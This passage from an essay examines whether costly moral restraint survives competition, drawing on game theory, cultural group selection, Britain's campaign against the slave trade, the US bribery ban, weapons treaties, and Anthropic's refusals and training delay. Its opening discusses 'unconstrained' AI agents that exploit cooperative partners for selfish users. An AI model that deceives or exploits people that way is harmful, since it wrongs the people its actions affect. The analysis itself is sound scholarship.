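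But other outcomes are possible. Suppose calling off a deal pays $2 million, and 40% of the population are cooperators. If many cooperators keep the unconstrained AI, a moral AI user may find strangers with unconstrained AIs worth the risk, because enough of them will cooperate. The selfish ones then exploit her as before. Ao and Wu prove that the selfish earn at least as much as the cooperators in every equilibrium, so a right to refuse can halt the decline but not reverse it.

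This last result depends on how little the moral AI can do. It can't defend itself against an unconstrained AI, and a person who refuses one deal can't look for another. Tennenholtz's programs, which cooperate only with programs that will cooperate in return, would give selfish users nobody to exploit. The model also doesn't include a timescale for changes in human preferences. If they change over generations, developers will have replaced the moral AI many times before its market disappears. Companies that copy the policies of richer rivals could change much faster.

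### What trust has to be worth

How much an honest agent gains over an unscrupulous one depends on what its partners know and on how well cheats can imitate it. Let V be the value of a partner's trust, q the chance that the partner looks into the agent's record, and f the chance that a cheat passes as honest when the partner looks. If cheating brings in an average of g per deal, honesty keeps up when

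q(1 − f)V > g

In the drug company example, refusing to lie cost an average of $600,000 per decision. If trust is worth $4 million, half the partners check whether a company is honest, and 40% of cheats pass as honest, then honesty gains $1.2 million, which more than covers the cost. If 80% of cheats pass, it gains only $400,000, which is less than the cost. Honest companies may still be better off than if nobody trusted anyone, but they lose market share to the cheats who pass as honest.

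Repeat dealing raises V, since a partner who trusts the company can bring it ten contracts instead of one. V depends just as much on partners being free to refuse a deal. If they have to deal with whoever turns up and can't change the terms, as when a single supplier controls a medicine, V is zero, because they can't act on a company's reputation even if they know exactly who is honest.

V is also zero when the victim has nothing to offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the parties to a contract like Gauthier's must be able to contribute something, or at least to threaten the arrangement. This requirement risks leaving severely disabled people, the global poor and animals outside justice. A company that refuses to run miserable digital minds can't expect business from them, and a group that leaves distant stars for whatever life may arise there will get nothing from that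 life for billions of years.

Outsiders can reward restraint by punishing companies that lack it, as when customers boycott a cruel employer or governments jointly penalize it. The reward then depends on how much these outsiders care and whether the company still needs anything from them.

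## How have costly moral norms survived among human groups?

A good reputation benefits the person who has it, but people also keep norms that may harm them more than they benefit them, such as a duty to risk their lives in battle beside strangers. One explanation is cultural group selection, in which norms spread because groups that hold them outlast, absorb or are imitated by other groups. Darwin proposed something like it in *The Descent of Man*, where he argued that a tribe whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the common good would defeat most other tribes.

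War is only one way for a group's norms to spread. A group with useful norms may also raise more children or attract migrants from places where life is worse. Its neighbours may copy its norms, which can be much quicker because no group has to die out first.

### What the group has to gain

Suppose two towns each have 100 drug companies of equal size. In the first town 90 are honest, and in the second only 10 are. An honest company grows two percentage points a year more slowly than a dishonest one in the same town. But customers prefer to buy from honest towns, so a wholly honest town would grow 10% a year, a wholly dishonest one wouldn't grow, and mixed towns would fall in between.

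After a year, honest companies' share of business has fallen from 90% to 89.8% in the first town and from 10% to 9.8% in the second. Yet their share of the two towns' combined business has risen from 50% to 51.4%, because the mostly honest town has grown much more. If the towns had started with 60 and 40 honest companies, the combined share would have fallen to 49.6%.

The Price equation, named after the geneticist George Price, gives the general rule. A norm that costs its followers gains share overall if

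group benefit / individual cost > (1 − F)/F

The benefit is how much faster a group grows when everyone follows the norm than when nobody does. The cost is how much more slowly a follower grows than a non-follower in the same group. F is the fraction of the variation in who follows the norm that lies between groups. It is 0 if every group has the same proportion of followers, and 1 if everyone in some groups follows the norm and nobody in the others does.

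In the example, the benefit is always five times the cost. That is enough for honesty to spread when the towns have 90 and 10 honest companies, because F is 0.64 and the benefit has to exceed only 0.56 times the cost. It is not enough when they have 60 and 40, because F is then 0.04 and the benefit has to exceed 24 times the cost.

Khan, in *Unitary mindfulness in collective action*, applies this rule to a 2009 study by Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath, who compared cultural and genetic differences between neighbouring nations. At the median F, the group benefit must be about 14 times the individual cost for a cultural trait and about 312 times for a genetic one. Genes mix when people marry across a border, but culture may not, because a woman who marries into another tribe may raise children with their father's language and values.

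Fourteen times is still a high threshold for a norm to meet, although F for a particular norm may be far from the median. A high F doesn't show that group selection has taken place, because other forces also affect how much groups differ. *Why cultural distance can promote or impede group-beneficial outcomes* (2024) lists migration and social learning among these forces.

The honest town won't stay honest by itself either. With a two-point handicap, its honest companies' share of the town's business would fall to half in about 120 years. Something has to maintain the difference between the towns, such as newcomers adopting local customs or neighbours punishing people who break them.

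Punishment can also help such norms survive. If the town fines dishonest companies enough to cancel their two-point lead, honest companies are no longer at a disadvantage, and honesty can spread even if it benefits the town only slightly. But fines can sustain a useless or cruel custom just as well. Competition between groups might then decide which of these well-enforced customs last.

### How fast clans disappear

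In 1995, Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used records from New Guinea to test whether groups die out often enough for selection between groups to sustain costly norms. Turchin writes in *The New Guinea Puzzle* that they calculated that 18% of clans among the Mae Enga people went extinct in each 25-year generation. An anthropologist who studied the Mae Enga estimated that war killed 35% of the men.

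Even at that rate, selection by extinction takes centuries. Suppose clans with a norm never die out, 18% of the others do in each generation, and offshoots of the survivors fill the gaps. The norm would take about 550 years to spread from a tenth of the clans to nine-tenths. If the norm only reduced a clan's risk of extinction from 18% to 12%, spreading that far would take about 1,550 years.

Turchin asks why New Guinea did not develop large, complex societies, even though it has had farming for almost as long as the Fertile Crescent and its clans competed intensely. Frequent group extinction evidently isn't enough to produce large-scale cooperation.

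### Strict communes

Communes offer a quicker test, because many began in the same country and each had to get its members to work for the common good. In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Bressler (2003) collected the rules and rituals that 83 nineteenth-century American communes imposed on their members. Their study is one of several suggesting that groups often last longer when they demand more of their members.

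One explanation is that strict rules keep out freeloaders. A ban on alcohol is a small sacrifice for someone who wants to spend a lifetime in the community, but a large one for someone who only wants free meals for the winter. *Why aren't we all hutterites?* develops this account of religious rituals as hard-to-fake signs of commitment. Such rules needn't be moral. A rule about hats could screen newcomers as well as a rule about honesty, so the evidence from communes supports the usefulness of demanding rules in general more than that of moral rules in particular.

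Sosis and Bressler's study may not be strong evidence that strict demands help communes survive. Bader, Mencken and Parker, in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, studied 454 modern American communes and found that population, age and land ownership affected survival, but that religion had no significant direct effect once they controlled for other differences. This doesn't refute Sosis and Bressler, because religious communes don't always ask more of their members than secular ones do. But strict communes might also have lasted because they were large or owned their land, rather than because they were strict.

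Some demanding rules can ruin a group even if they unite it. The Shakers, a Protestant sect that flourished in the United States in the early nineteenth century, required celibacy, so they could gain new members only through conversion and adoption. They had several thousand members at their peak and now have only a handful. The Amish also follow demanding rules, refusing military service and, in most communities, cars. But they have large families, most of their children join the church, and their population has been doubling roughly every twenty years.

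If couples in a community average six children and 85% of those children stay, the community grows to about 2.5 times its size each generation. It would still grow if only half of them stayed. A celibate community has to recruit an outsider for every member who dies to keep its numbers steady. A rule's effect on births and recruitment therefore matters more to a group's survival than the money or comfort members give up to follow it. However, a fast-growing group that avoids high office and armed force may gain little power.

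### One wife each

Rules that restrain the powerful are especially hard to explain, because the powerful usually have the most say over the rules. *The puzzle of monogamous marriage* (Henrich, Boyd and Richerson, 2012) notes that about 85% of societies in the anthropological record have let men marry several wives. Rich men had the most to lose from a limit of one wife, yet monogamy spread across Europe and then much of the world. The paper argues that monogamy spread because it helped the societies that adopted it, largely by reducing the number of unmarried men.

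Henrich and colleagues give the example of a society with 20 men and 20 women. The man of highest status has four wives, the next has three, three more have two each, and seven have one. The other eight men have none. Henrich and colleagues then cite evidence that unmarried men commit more crime. One study followed boys from a Massachusetts reform school until they were 70 and found that they were 35% less likely to commit a crime while married. In China, where provinces introduced the one-child policy at different times, each additional man per 100 women was associated with a 3% rise in property and violent crime.

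*High rates of polygyny do not lock large proportions of men* (Gaddy, Sear and Fortunato, 2025) challenges the first step, the claim that polygyny leaves many men without wives. The example assumes equal numbers of men and women looking to marry. In a growing population where men marry younger women, there are more brides than grooms. With 50 women and 40 men, ten men can have two wives each and the other 30 can still marry.

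Gaddy and colleagues used 84 million census records from 30 countries to test whether polygyny leaves more men unmarried. They compared areas within each country across 74 censuses. Areas with more polygyny had significantly more unmarried men in only six censuses, and significantly fewer in 34. The evidence that unmarried men commit more crime is unaffected, but it no longer gives much reason to think that monogamy prevents crime.

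Monogamy might have helped societies in other ways. Henrich and colleagues cite a study of 22 African countries in which children in polygynous families were 24% more likely to die. But Gaddy and colleagues cite a growing body of work suggesting that other differences between the families may explain such patterns. *Greater wealth inequality, less polygyny*, which uses data from 29 populations, explains monogamy without appealing to competition between groups. In unequal farming societies, fewer men could afford a second wife, and each additional wife brought a rich man a smaller gain in reproductive success.

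Japan adopted laws against polygyny in 1880, China in 1953 and India in 1955, as these countries sought to emulate the West. People who copy a successful society also copy things that had nothing to do with its success, so monogamy could have spread this way without being useful.

### Whom the norms protect

Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, tested a prediction of the theory among herders in northern Kenya. If competition between groups had shaped the herders' norms, those norms should favour cooperation with strangers from culturally similar groups. They questioned 759 people from nine clans in four ethnic groups, the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana, and used answers about 49 norms to calculate F for each pair of groups. The herders also judged 16 short stories in which someone could help or harm a stranger,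 for instance by sharing a well or stealing livestock.

F, a measure of how much groups differ, was at most 0.058 between clans of the same ethnic group but ranged from 0.087 to 0.215 between ethnic groups. By the Price rule, a norm that helps the whole ethnic group can therefore spread if its benefit is roughly four to ten times its cost, while a norm that helps only a clan needs a benefit at least 16 times its cost. An increase in F from 0.05 to 0.15 also nearly halved the predicted chance that a person would endorse cooperating.

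The causation could also run the other way, since groups at peace trade, intermarry and pick up each other's customs. Distance is also hard to rule out because, although it had no significant effect of its own, its correlation with F was 0.93. The norms about raiding are better evidence, because they predicted cooperation best and had the weakest correlation with distance, at 0.63.

People can also put prudence ahead of cultural similarity when deciding whom to help. The Rendille endorsed helping the Samburu more often than helping another Rendille clan, although they had more in common culturally with the other clan. The Rendille are few and militarily weak, and they depend on staying friendly with the Samburu.

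These norms require little restraint toward people outside the ethnic group. Turkana norms deter a man from raiding nearly a million other Turkana, but encourage him to raid other peoples' cattle. In one Turkana area, cattle raiding causes half of all deaths among adult men, and elders periodically try to negotiate peace. This pattern matches the theory, which, according to *The Evolutionary-Ecological Basis of Xenophilia*, predicts that norms of warfare will appear along boundaries between different cultures and that peace is more likely where cultures are similar.

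Handley and Mathew give the example of two populations. One forbids stealing livestock from anyone who keeps the same rule, and the other forbids stealing only from relatives. The first does better because its members don't rob one another. But suppose a third population forbids stealing from anybody. Its members don't rob one another either, but they take no livestock from outsiders, who still raid them. Unless raiding does the raiders more harm than good, this population falls behind the first.

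Competition between groups can therefore preserve a rule against robbing one's own people while eliminating any rule against robbing outsiders. Sometimes moral norms extend to a larger group. The Borana in the study, whom Islam has strongly influenced, were the most willing to help strangers from other ethnic groups. Handley and Mathew suggest that selection may also be acting on groups as large as religions.

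### Pinker's objections

The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that any of this should be called selection. In *The False Allure of Group Selection* (2012), he argues that natural selection requires things that copy themselves over many generations with random errors. The Roman Empire prevailed by growing, under institutions its leaders designed, rather than by producing copies of itself that outnumbered other empires' copies. Pinker considers it just history that groups with strong governments and good armies expand.

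In *Too late*, Henrich replied that models of cultural group selection had already proved useful. In any case, the share of people who follow a norm doesn't depend on whether the norm arose by accident or design. If groups whose members keep promises outgrow other groups, a larger share of people will keep promises. Pinker accepts that norms of tribal loyalty can help a culture expand.

Pinker argues that groups have often won through coercion rather than altruism. The first complex states relied on slavery and savage punishments. Later armies were full of mercenaries, pardoned criminals and conscripts, and in the First World War some soldiers had orders to shoot comrades who wouldn't advance. He concludes that organised groups beat selfish ones, whether or not their members are altruistic. If so, a state that refuses to terrorise its own soldiers may be giving up an advantage.

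Pinker also argues that reciprocity and reputation explain most human cooperation. In laboratory games where players can pay into a common pot, contributions typically fall towards zero unless players can punish freeloaders. People also contribute more when their reputations are at stake. This explains why people obey norms that others enforce better than it explains why a norm protects a million Turkana strangers but not neighbouring groups. Handley and Mathew argue that self-interest alone should have produced norms of peace with neighbours too, given how many men die in raids. The two explanations needn't conflict, since punishment and reputation could maintain each group's norms while competition between groups determines which norms spread.

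### When few groups are left

Cultural group selection works reliably only when there are many groups. A norm that gives a group a 60% chance of winning each war will probably spread through a thousand warring clans, but in a world of two superpowers it has a 40% chance of disappearing in the first war.

The process also slows down when groups last longer. If 18% of clans without the norm died out every thousand years instead of every 25 years, the norm would need about 22,000 years to spread from 10% to 90% of clans, even if it fully protected every clan that had it from extinction. Long before then, even a handicap of 0.1 percentage points a year would have nearly eliminated the norm within each group.

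If all groups merge into one, there is no variation between groups, so F is zero and no benefit is large enough to satisfy the Price rule. People also have no other society to copy or move to. A world government could still enforce honesty, but if it stopped, or enforced a cruel rule instead, it would have no better-run neighbour to lose to. It would also have no outsiders to raid, which removes one reason for hostile norms to spread.

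Settling space could create many groups again. Colonies light-years apart would seldom mix, so F could be high. The frontier colonies in Hanson's model also reproduce as Pinker requires, since each founds others like itself. But selection among them would favour whatever helped them found new colonies quickly. Honesty might spread if it helped colonists build ships faster, but a rule of leaving unclaimed stars alone would not spread, because colonies that kept it would not settle new stars.

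## What happened to states and firms that paid for moral restraint?

Competition between groups tends to preserve rules that protect a group's own members and eliminate rules that protect outsiders. Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is the most expensive known exception. The campaign mainly benefited Africans, and Britain kept it up for sixty years while other countries took over the business Britain had given up.

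### Britain and the slave trade

Between 1791 and 1805, British ships carried about half the slaves who crossed the Atlantic. British colonies, which ran on slave labour, produced 55% of the world's sugar. Parliament banned the trade in 1806 and 1807, and in 1833 it voted to free the slaves in the colonies. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), estimate that suppressing the trade cost Britain about 1.8% of its national income a year, on average, from 1808 to 1867. By comparison, rich countries' untied development aid averaged 0.23% of national income between 1975 and 1996.

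| Source of loss | Share of national income per year |
|---|---|
| Slave trade, including supplies to slave traders | 0.55% |
| Exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24% |
| Shipping sugar | 0.23% |
| Exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Naval patrols, diplomacy and courts | 0.05% |

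These rows add up to 1.95%. They match the published total of 1.78% only if the exports to West Africa are left out, perhaps because the first row already counts some of the same goods.

The campaign's famous patrols and its diplomacy made up less than 3% of its cost. Most of the rest was business Britain lost. American, French and Spanish traders took over its markets in West Africa. In the 35 years after the ban, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. Britain's share of the world's sugar had dropped from 55% to 15% by 1850.

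That is a severe loss of share in one industry, but it did much less harm to British power. If the 1.8% of income lost each year had all come out of investments that would have earned 5%, growth would have been 0.09 points a year lower, not 1.8. After sixty years, the economy would have been about 5% smaller than it could have been. The British economy roughly tripled over the same period.

About 5,000 Britons also died in the campaign, mostly from disease, and it may have damaged Britain's security. In 1841 the French public grew angry that the Royal Navy was stopping French merchant ships. Kaufmann and Pape argue that the quarrel helped end Britain's alliance with France and pushed Britain towards Russia, which made the tsar overconfident and so contributed to the Crimean War. If they are right, this was the campaign's greatest harm to Britain, since about 20,000 British soldiers died in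 that war. But Britain and France were already at odds over Egypt and Syria, so it is hard to say how much of this the patrols caused.

Slave traders responded by changing flags. The United States banned slave imports in 1808 but did almost nothing until 1862 to stop slavers from sailing under the American flag. An average of 525,000 slaves per decade crossed the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850, compared with 771,000 in the 1790s. The trade ended only after Britain made Brazil and Cuba enforce their own bans, in Brazil's case after a short war. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) describes how decades of negotiation produced one of the first international treaty regimes and a growing international consensus against slavery, particularly from the mid-1840s.

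Britain's moral rule against trading in slaves still allowed it to attack slave ships, so it could use the world's strongest navy to impose the rule on its rivals. A pacifist country that also objected to slavery would have lost the sugar market and been unable to stop the trade.

### Why Britain kept paying

The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that slavery in the sugar islands was already declining and that abolishing it served British capitalism. If Williams was right, Britain gave up little. Kaufmann and Pape regard his view as discredited, because Britain's shares of the slave trade and sugar production were rising when Parliament acted. Some economic historians still defend an economic explanation.

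The West African bases of Britain's anti-slavery patrols were thousands of miles from the valuable trade routes, so foreign governments' suspicion that the patrols were a cover for controlling the seas is unconvincing. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes a study by Gwee and Tan of parliamentary votes on whether to end the patrols, which found that ideology explained support for them better than anything else.

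The ideology was less selfless than it may sound. According to Kaufmann and Pape, the Protestant Dissenters at the core of the movement saw the slave trade as part of a corrupt English society that they had a religious duty to reform. They succeeded partly because the main political factions sometimes needed their votes. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* warns against mythologising the campaign and concludes from it that liberals should use force sparingly.

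Motives were more mixed in Denmark, which decided to abolish its slave trade before Britain did. The minister behind the decision was both a reformer and the largest slave owner in the Danish West Indies. The trade mattered little to the Danish economy, and its forts in Africa were expensive. The government also expected to lose the trade anyway, because it thought Britain and France would soon abolish theirs and press smaller countries to follow.

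### Refusing to bribe

In 1977 the United States made it a crime for its companies to bribe foreign officials, after more than 400 of them had admitted to questionable payments. Their foreign competitors remained free to bribe, and companies in Germany and France could deduct foreign bribes from their taxes.

In a 1981 survey by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, more than 30% of the responding American companies with foreign business said the law had made them lose some of that business. In 1995 the Commerce Department reported nearly 100 recent cases in which foreign companies had used bribery to undercut American bidders for contracts worth $45 billion.

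Both figures probably exaggerate the damage. A company that loses a contract has an incentive to blame a competitor's bribe, but it may have lost anyway. It also loses only the profit on the contract, and its staff can work on something else. If American companies would otherwise have won half of the $45 billion and made a 10% profit, they lost $2.25 billion.

Economists disagreed about whether the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 hurt American trade and investment. John Graham (1984) compared American exports to countries with more and less bribery and found no sign that the law had hurt them. James Hines (1995) found that four measures of American business activity, including direct investment and aircraft sales, fell in bribery-prone countries after 1977. Shang-Jin Wei later found that American investors avoided corrupt countries, but not clearly more than investors from other rich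 countries did.

Hines's result is the best evidence for a real handicap, because it compares how one country's companies did in places where the ban should have mattered and places where it shouldn't have. But a debt crisis hit Latin America a few years after the law passed, and anything that made bribery-prone countries worse places to do business could look like an effect of the ban. The law may also have handicapped companies less than full compliance would have, since prosecutors brought few cases for decades and some companies kept paying bribes through local agents.

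For about twenty years, the United States followed the rule alone while pressing other rich countries to adopt it. They did so in an OECD convention signed in 1997, which removed much of the handicap by binding the main rivals too. In 2008 the German company Siemens paid about $1.6 billion to American and German authorities to settle bribery cases.

The United States, the first country to ban foreign bribery, later loosened its enforcement. In February 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to stop opening new foreign bribery cases for 180 days, on the grounds that strict enforcement put American companies at a disadvantage. That complaint had lost much of its basis as other countries joined the convention against foreign bribery, although China and India never did. The department resumed opening cases in June under guidelines that favour those in which bribery has hurt identifiable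 American competitors. The law is still in force.

### Weapons that a rival keeps

In 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention extended the ban to every country that joined, but without inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, after defectors had described the programme.

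The United States suffered no obvious harm from keeping the ban on biological weapons for two decades while its main rival, the Soviet Union, secretly broke it. American nuclear weapons already deterred a Soviet attack, so Nixon was giving up a weapon he had little use for. The Soviet Union spent heavily on weapons that it never used against an enemy. The outcome might have been very different if there had been a war, so the United States avoided harm partly through luck.

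Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were in a worse position over landmines because they had joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines and Russia had not. Finland, which joined in 2012, had destroyed about a million mines. In 2025, three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, all five countries decided to leave the treaty.

A landmine is mainly a defensive weapon, and it can cost only a few dollars. A mine ban therefore does the most harm to a country that expects to be invaded and can't afford enough troops to guard its whole border. This means the ban can handicap a country that already refuses to strike first.

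The five countries also had to decide early. A withdrawal takes effect six months after a country gives notice, and if the country is at war by then, it stays bound until the war ends. This makes it harder to leave during a war, when the temptation is greatest, but it also gives a government that fears an invasion a reason to leave while still at peace, as these five did. Norway, which also borders Russia, chose to stay, so the threat alone doesn't explain who left.

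### What two refusals cost Anthropic

Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, had let the US Defense Department use it except, mainly, for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded permission for all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The company already permitted offensive cyber operations.

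Anthropic's constraints were partly practical. It told the department that Claude could not yet handle autonomous warfare reliably, so the company might drop its refusal to allow that use as the model improves. It also called the limits essential to its purpose and its "deeply held values".

Secretary of War Pete Hegseth replied in February 2026 that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. When Anthropic still refused, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal with the department.

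Anthropic's most certain loss was an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies also stopped using Claude. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic whether it was safe to remain customers.

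Anthropic told the court that if the full ban stood, the company could lose at least half of its defence-related revenue and billions of dollars in 2026. As the plaintiff, it had reason to describe the harm as large. In public, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed that the formal designation left the vast majority of customers unaffected. The two statements are compatible because the designation was much narrower than the ban Hegseth had announced.

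A court order in March suspended most of these measures. In August the judge ruled that they were unlawful retaliation, mainly for Anthropic's public criticism, and that the government hadn't shown it would have imposed them over the refusal alone. On the judge's account, Anthropic lost a customer by refusing the two uses, as the department was always free to buy elsewhere, but the wider ban was a response to its public criticism.

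But the department also designated Anthropic a risk under another law, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation in September (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. By then, the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, by its own account in Fortune (2026).

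The company kept growing despite this. Its annualized revenue, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion within months, according to Particle News. The lost agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 1% of the February figure. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* reported that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in valuation.

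The refusal doesn't explain this growth. Demand for Claude was straining Anthropic's supply of computing power, which may also explain why the loss did so little damage. When a company can't serve all its customers, it can resell the capacity that one of them gives up. Had demand been weak, the same refusal would have left Anthropic with idle computers.

The stand may have attracted some customers and employees, but no published figure shows how many. According to an analysis from Fudan University, Anthropic uses its red lines to build a reputation for responsibility that strengthens its market position. If that is its only motive, the refusal was an investment that the company should be expected to drop once it is no longer profitable. The risk also remains. In its October prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that government actions could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation, according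 to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

### Six weeks' delay

In November 2026, Anthropic chose, without any such pressure, to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights from theft. It also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety-related work, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

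*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial", since leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the pause to affect the technology itself much less, because research continues and most of the progress still happens. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in the group's model the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which is probably a slight underestimate.

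Both assessments could be right. A product that arrives six weeks late can lose six weeks of sales to a rival, even if the research behind it has hardly slowed. The forecast is about when dangerous capabilities will arrive, not directly about Anthropic's market share.

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to help build better ones. Lifland expects that continuing this practice would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. This estimate uses the AI Futures Project's own model, so it isn't independent of Lifland's. A short wait has more effect than the longer training delay because it repeats with every new model.

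Amodei wants the law to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Comparing that with 14 days gives a rough idea of how much restraint Anthropic will accept alone.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). But they had fallen below their initial price the week before, and investors may have been reacting to something else, so one morning's trading is weak evidence that the delay costs the company little money.

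### Policies that depend on rivals

After Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. Agreeing that everyone should slow down requires much less sacrifice than slowing down first. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. OpenAI argued in June that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

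Some AI developers' safety policies depend partly on what their rivals do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows the company to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 said the company might lower its requirements in a similar case, because it would then add little to the danger.

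These scruples give way at a threshold that depends on what competitors do. This limits the handicap, since no rival can get far ahead just by being reckless, but it also lets the least careful developer weaken everyone else's safeguards. Two companies that each insist on staying safer than the other can't lower each other's standards, but a third company with no such rule could lower both companies' standards almost to its own.

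Amodei (2026) hopes that responsible practices will spread to competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is partner choice in the job market, and it is plausible where a few researchers are worth a lot. But Amodei is describing his own company's success and doesn't count the practices that nobody copied. He also says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead.

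Others doubt that the restraint is sincere. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who responded to Anthropic's earlier proposal for a coordinated pause by saying he thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. The later delay is only modest evidence against this, because the company kept its research going and plans to start training in January.

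### The companies nobody writes about

Suppose 1,000 companies refuse to pay bribes and another 1,000 pay them. Twenty years later, 200 of the honest companies and 400 of the others are still in business, so honesty halved a company's chance of surviving. A researcher who interviews the survivors will still meet 200 honest executives, many of whom sincerely believe that honesty was good for business.

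The historical cases have a similar problem, because they involve states and firms that were already strong. Kaufmann and Pape chose Britain because it was the most extreme example of costly moral action they could find. Britain had the strongest navy in the world, the United States had the largest economy when it banned foreign bribery, and Anthropic was one of the leading AI developers when it refused the Defense Department. A poor country that gave up 55% of the world's sugar might not have lasted sixty years, and a start-up that lost its largest customer might have closed within months. Strong states and firms can survive restraint that would ruin weak ones, so their survival doesn't prove that restraint did them little harm.

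On the other hand, the known cases may overstate the losses from an ordinary scruple, because historians write about restraint when it leads to large losses or when somebody abandons it. A company that has never considered bribing anyone, and has never lost a contract as a result, doesn't appear in a survey of lost business.

Even a complete list of the states and firms that survived or failed wouldn't show how each would have done without the constraint. To measure how much Anthropic lost by refusing the department's terms, we would need to compare it with an otherwise identical company that accepted them. OpenAI is a poor substitute because it had different products, investors and customers before the dispute began.

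A sudden change in the rules offers a better comparison, provided the change had nothing to do with how well the companies were doing. The 2025 pause in American enforcement could allow a test of Hines's findings in reverse. If American companies lost business because of the bribery ban, their share of business in bribery-prone countries should now rise relative to their share elsewhere. The test will be slow, though, because prosecutors have at least five years to bring a bribery case. That is longer than a presidential term, so a cautious company may keep refusing to bribe until it knows who will enforce the law next.

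## Can a scrupulous agent let others do what it refuses to do?

A company that won't bribe officials can hire a local intermediary and never ask how the intermediary wins contracts. An agent that can buy the results of an act it refuses to commit may regain much of the advantage it loses by refusing, but it also pays someone else to do what its scruple forbids.

### Splitting the gain

Suppose a drug contains an ingredient that costs $80 a unit to make, plus a $20 fee to the inventor of the process. An honest drug company pays the fee. A rival uses a stolen copy of the process and pays nothing. Each sells a million units a year at $110, so the honest company earns a profit of $10 million and its rival earns $30 million.

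The rival then offers to make the ingredient for the honest company at $90, which splits the $20 saving evenly. The honest company's profit doubles to $20 million without it stealing anything itself. But the rival also makes an extra $10 million, and the inventor loses the $20 million a year that the honest company used to pay.

If the two companies are the same size and reinvest their profits, the gap between their profits largely determines how fast the honest one loses market share.

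| Price of the ingredient | Honest company's profit | Rival's profit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | $10 million | $30 million | $20 million |
| $85 | $25 million | $35 million | $10 million |
| $90 | $20 million | $40 million | $20 million |
| $95 | $15 million | $45 million | $30 million |
| $99 | $11 million | $49 million | $38 million |

Buying from its rival narrows the honest company's handicap only if the honest company gets more than half of the saving. An even split leaves the gap unchanged. At $95, the deal makes the honest company richer, but it loses market share faster than before.

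A separate supplier charging $90 would cut the rival's lead to $10 million. But that supplier, which has no more scruples about theft than the rival, would earn $10 million. If several such suppliers competed, the price would fall towards $80 and the honest company's handicap would almost disappear.

### Whose acts does the rule cover?

Some rules are easy to keep by letting others do what the rules forbid, without wronging anyone. *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (Pelc 2025) gives the example of a Jewish and a Christian colleague who swap shifts, so that the first works at Christmas and the second on the Jewish Sabbath. Neither thinks the other is doing anything wrong, so neither is trading for something they object to.

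A rule against lying can have the same structure. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes a duty to be truthful oneself that doesn't extend to preventing other people's lies. If a side constraint against theft works this way, the honest company may buy the ingredient. Concern for inventors would rule out the purchase, because the inventor loses $20 a unit no matter who steals.

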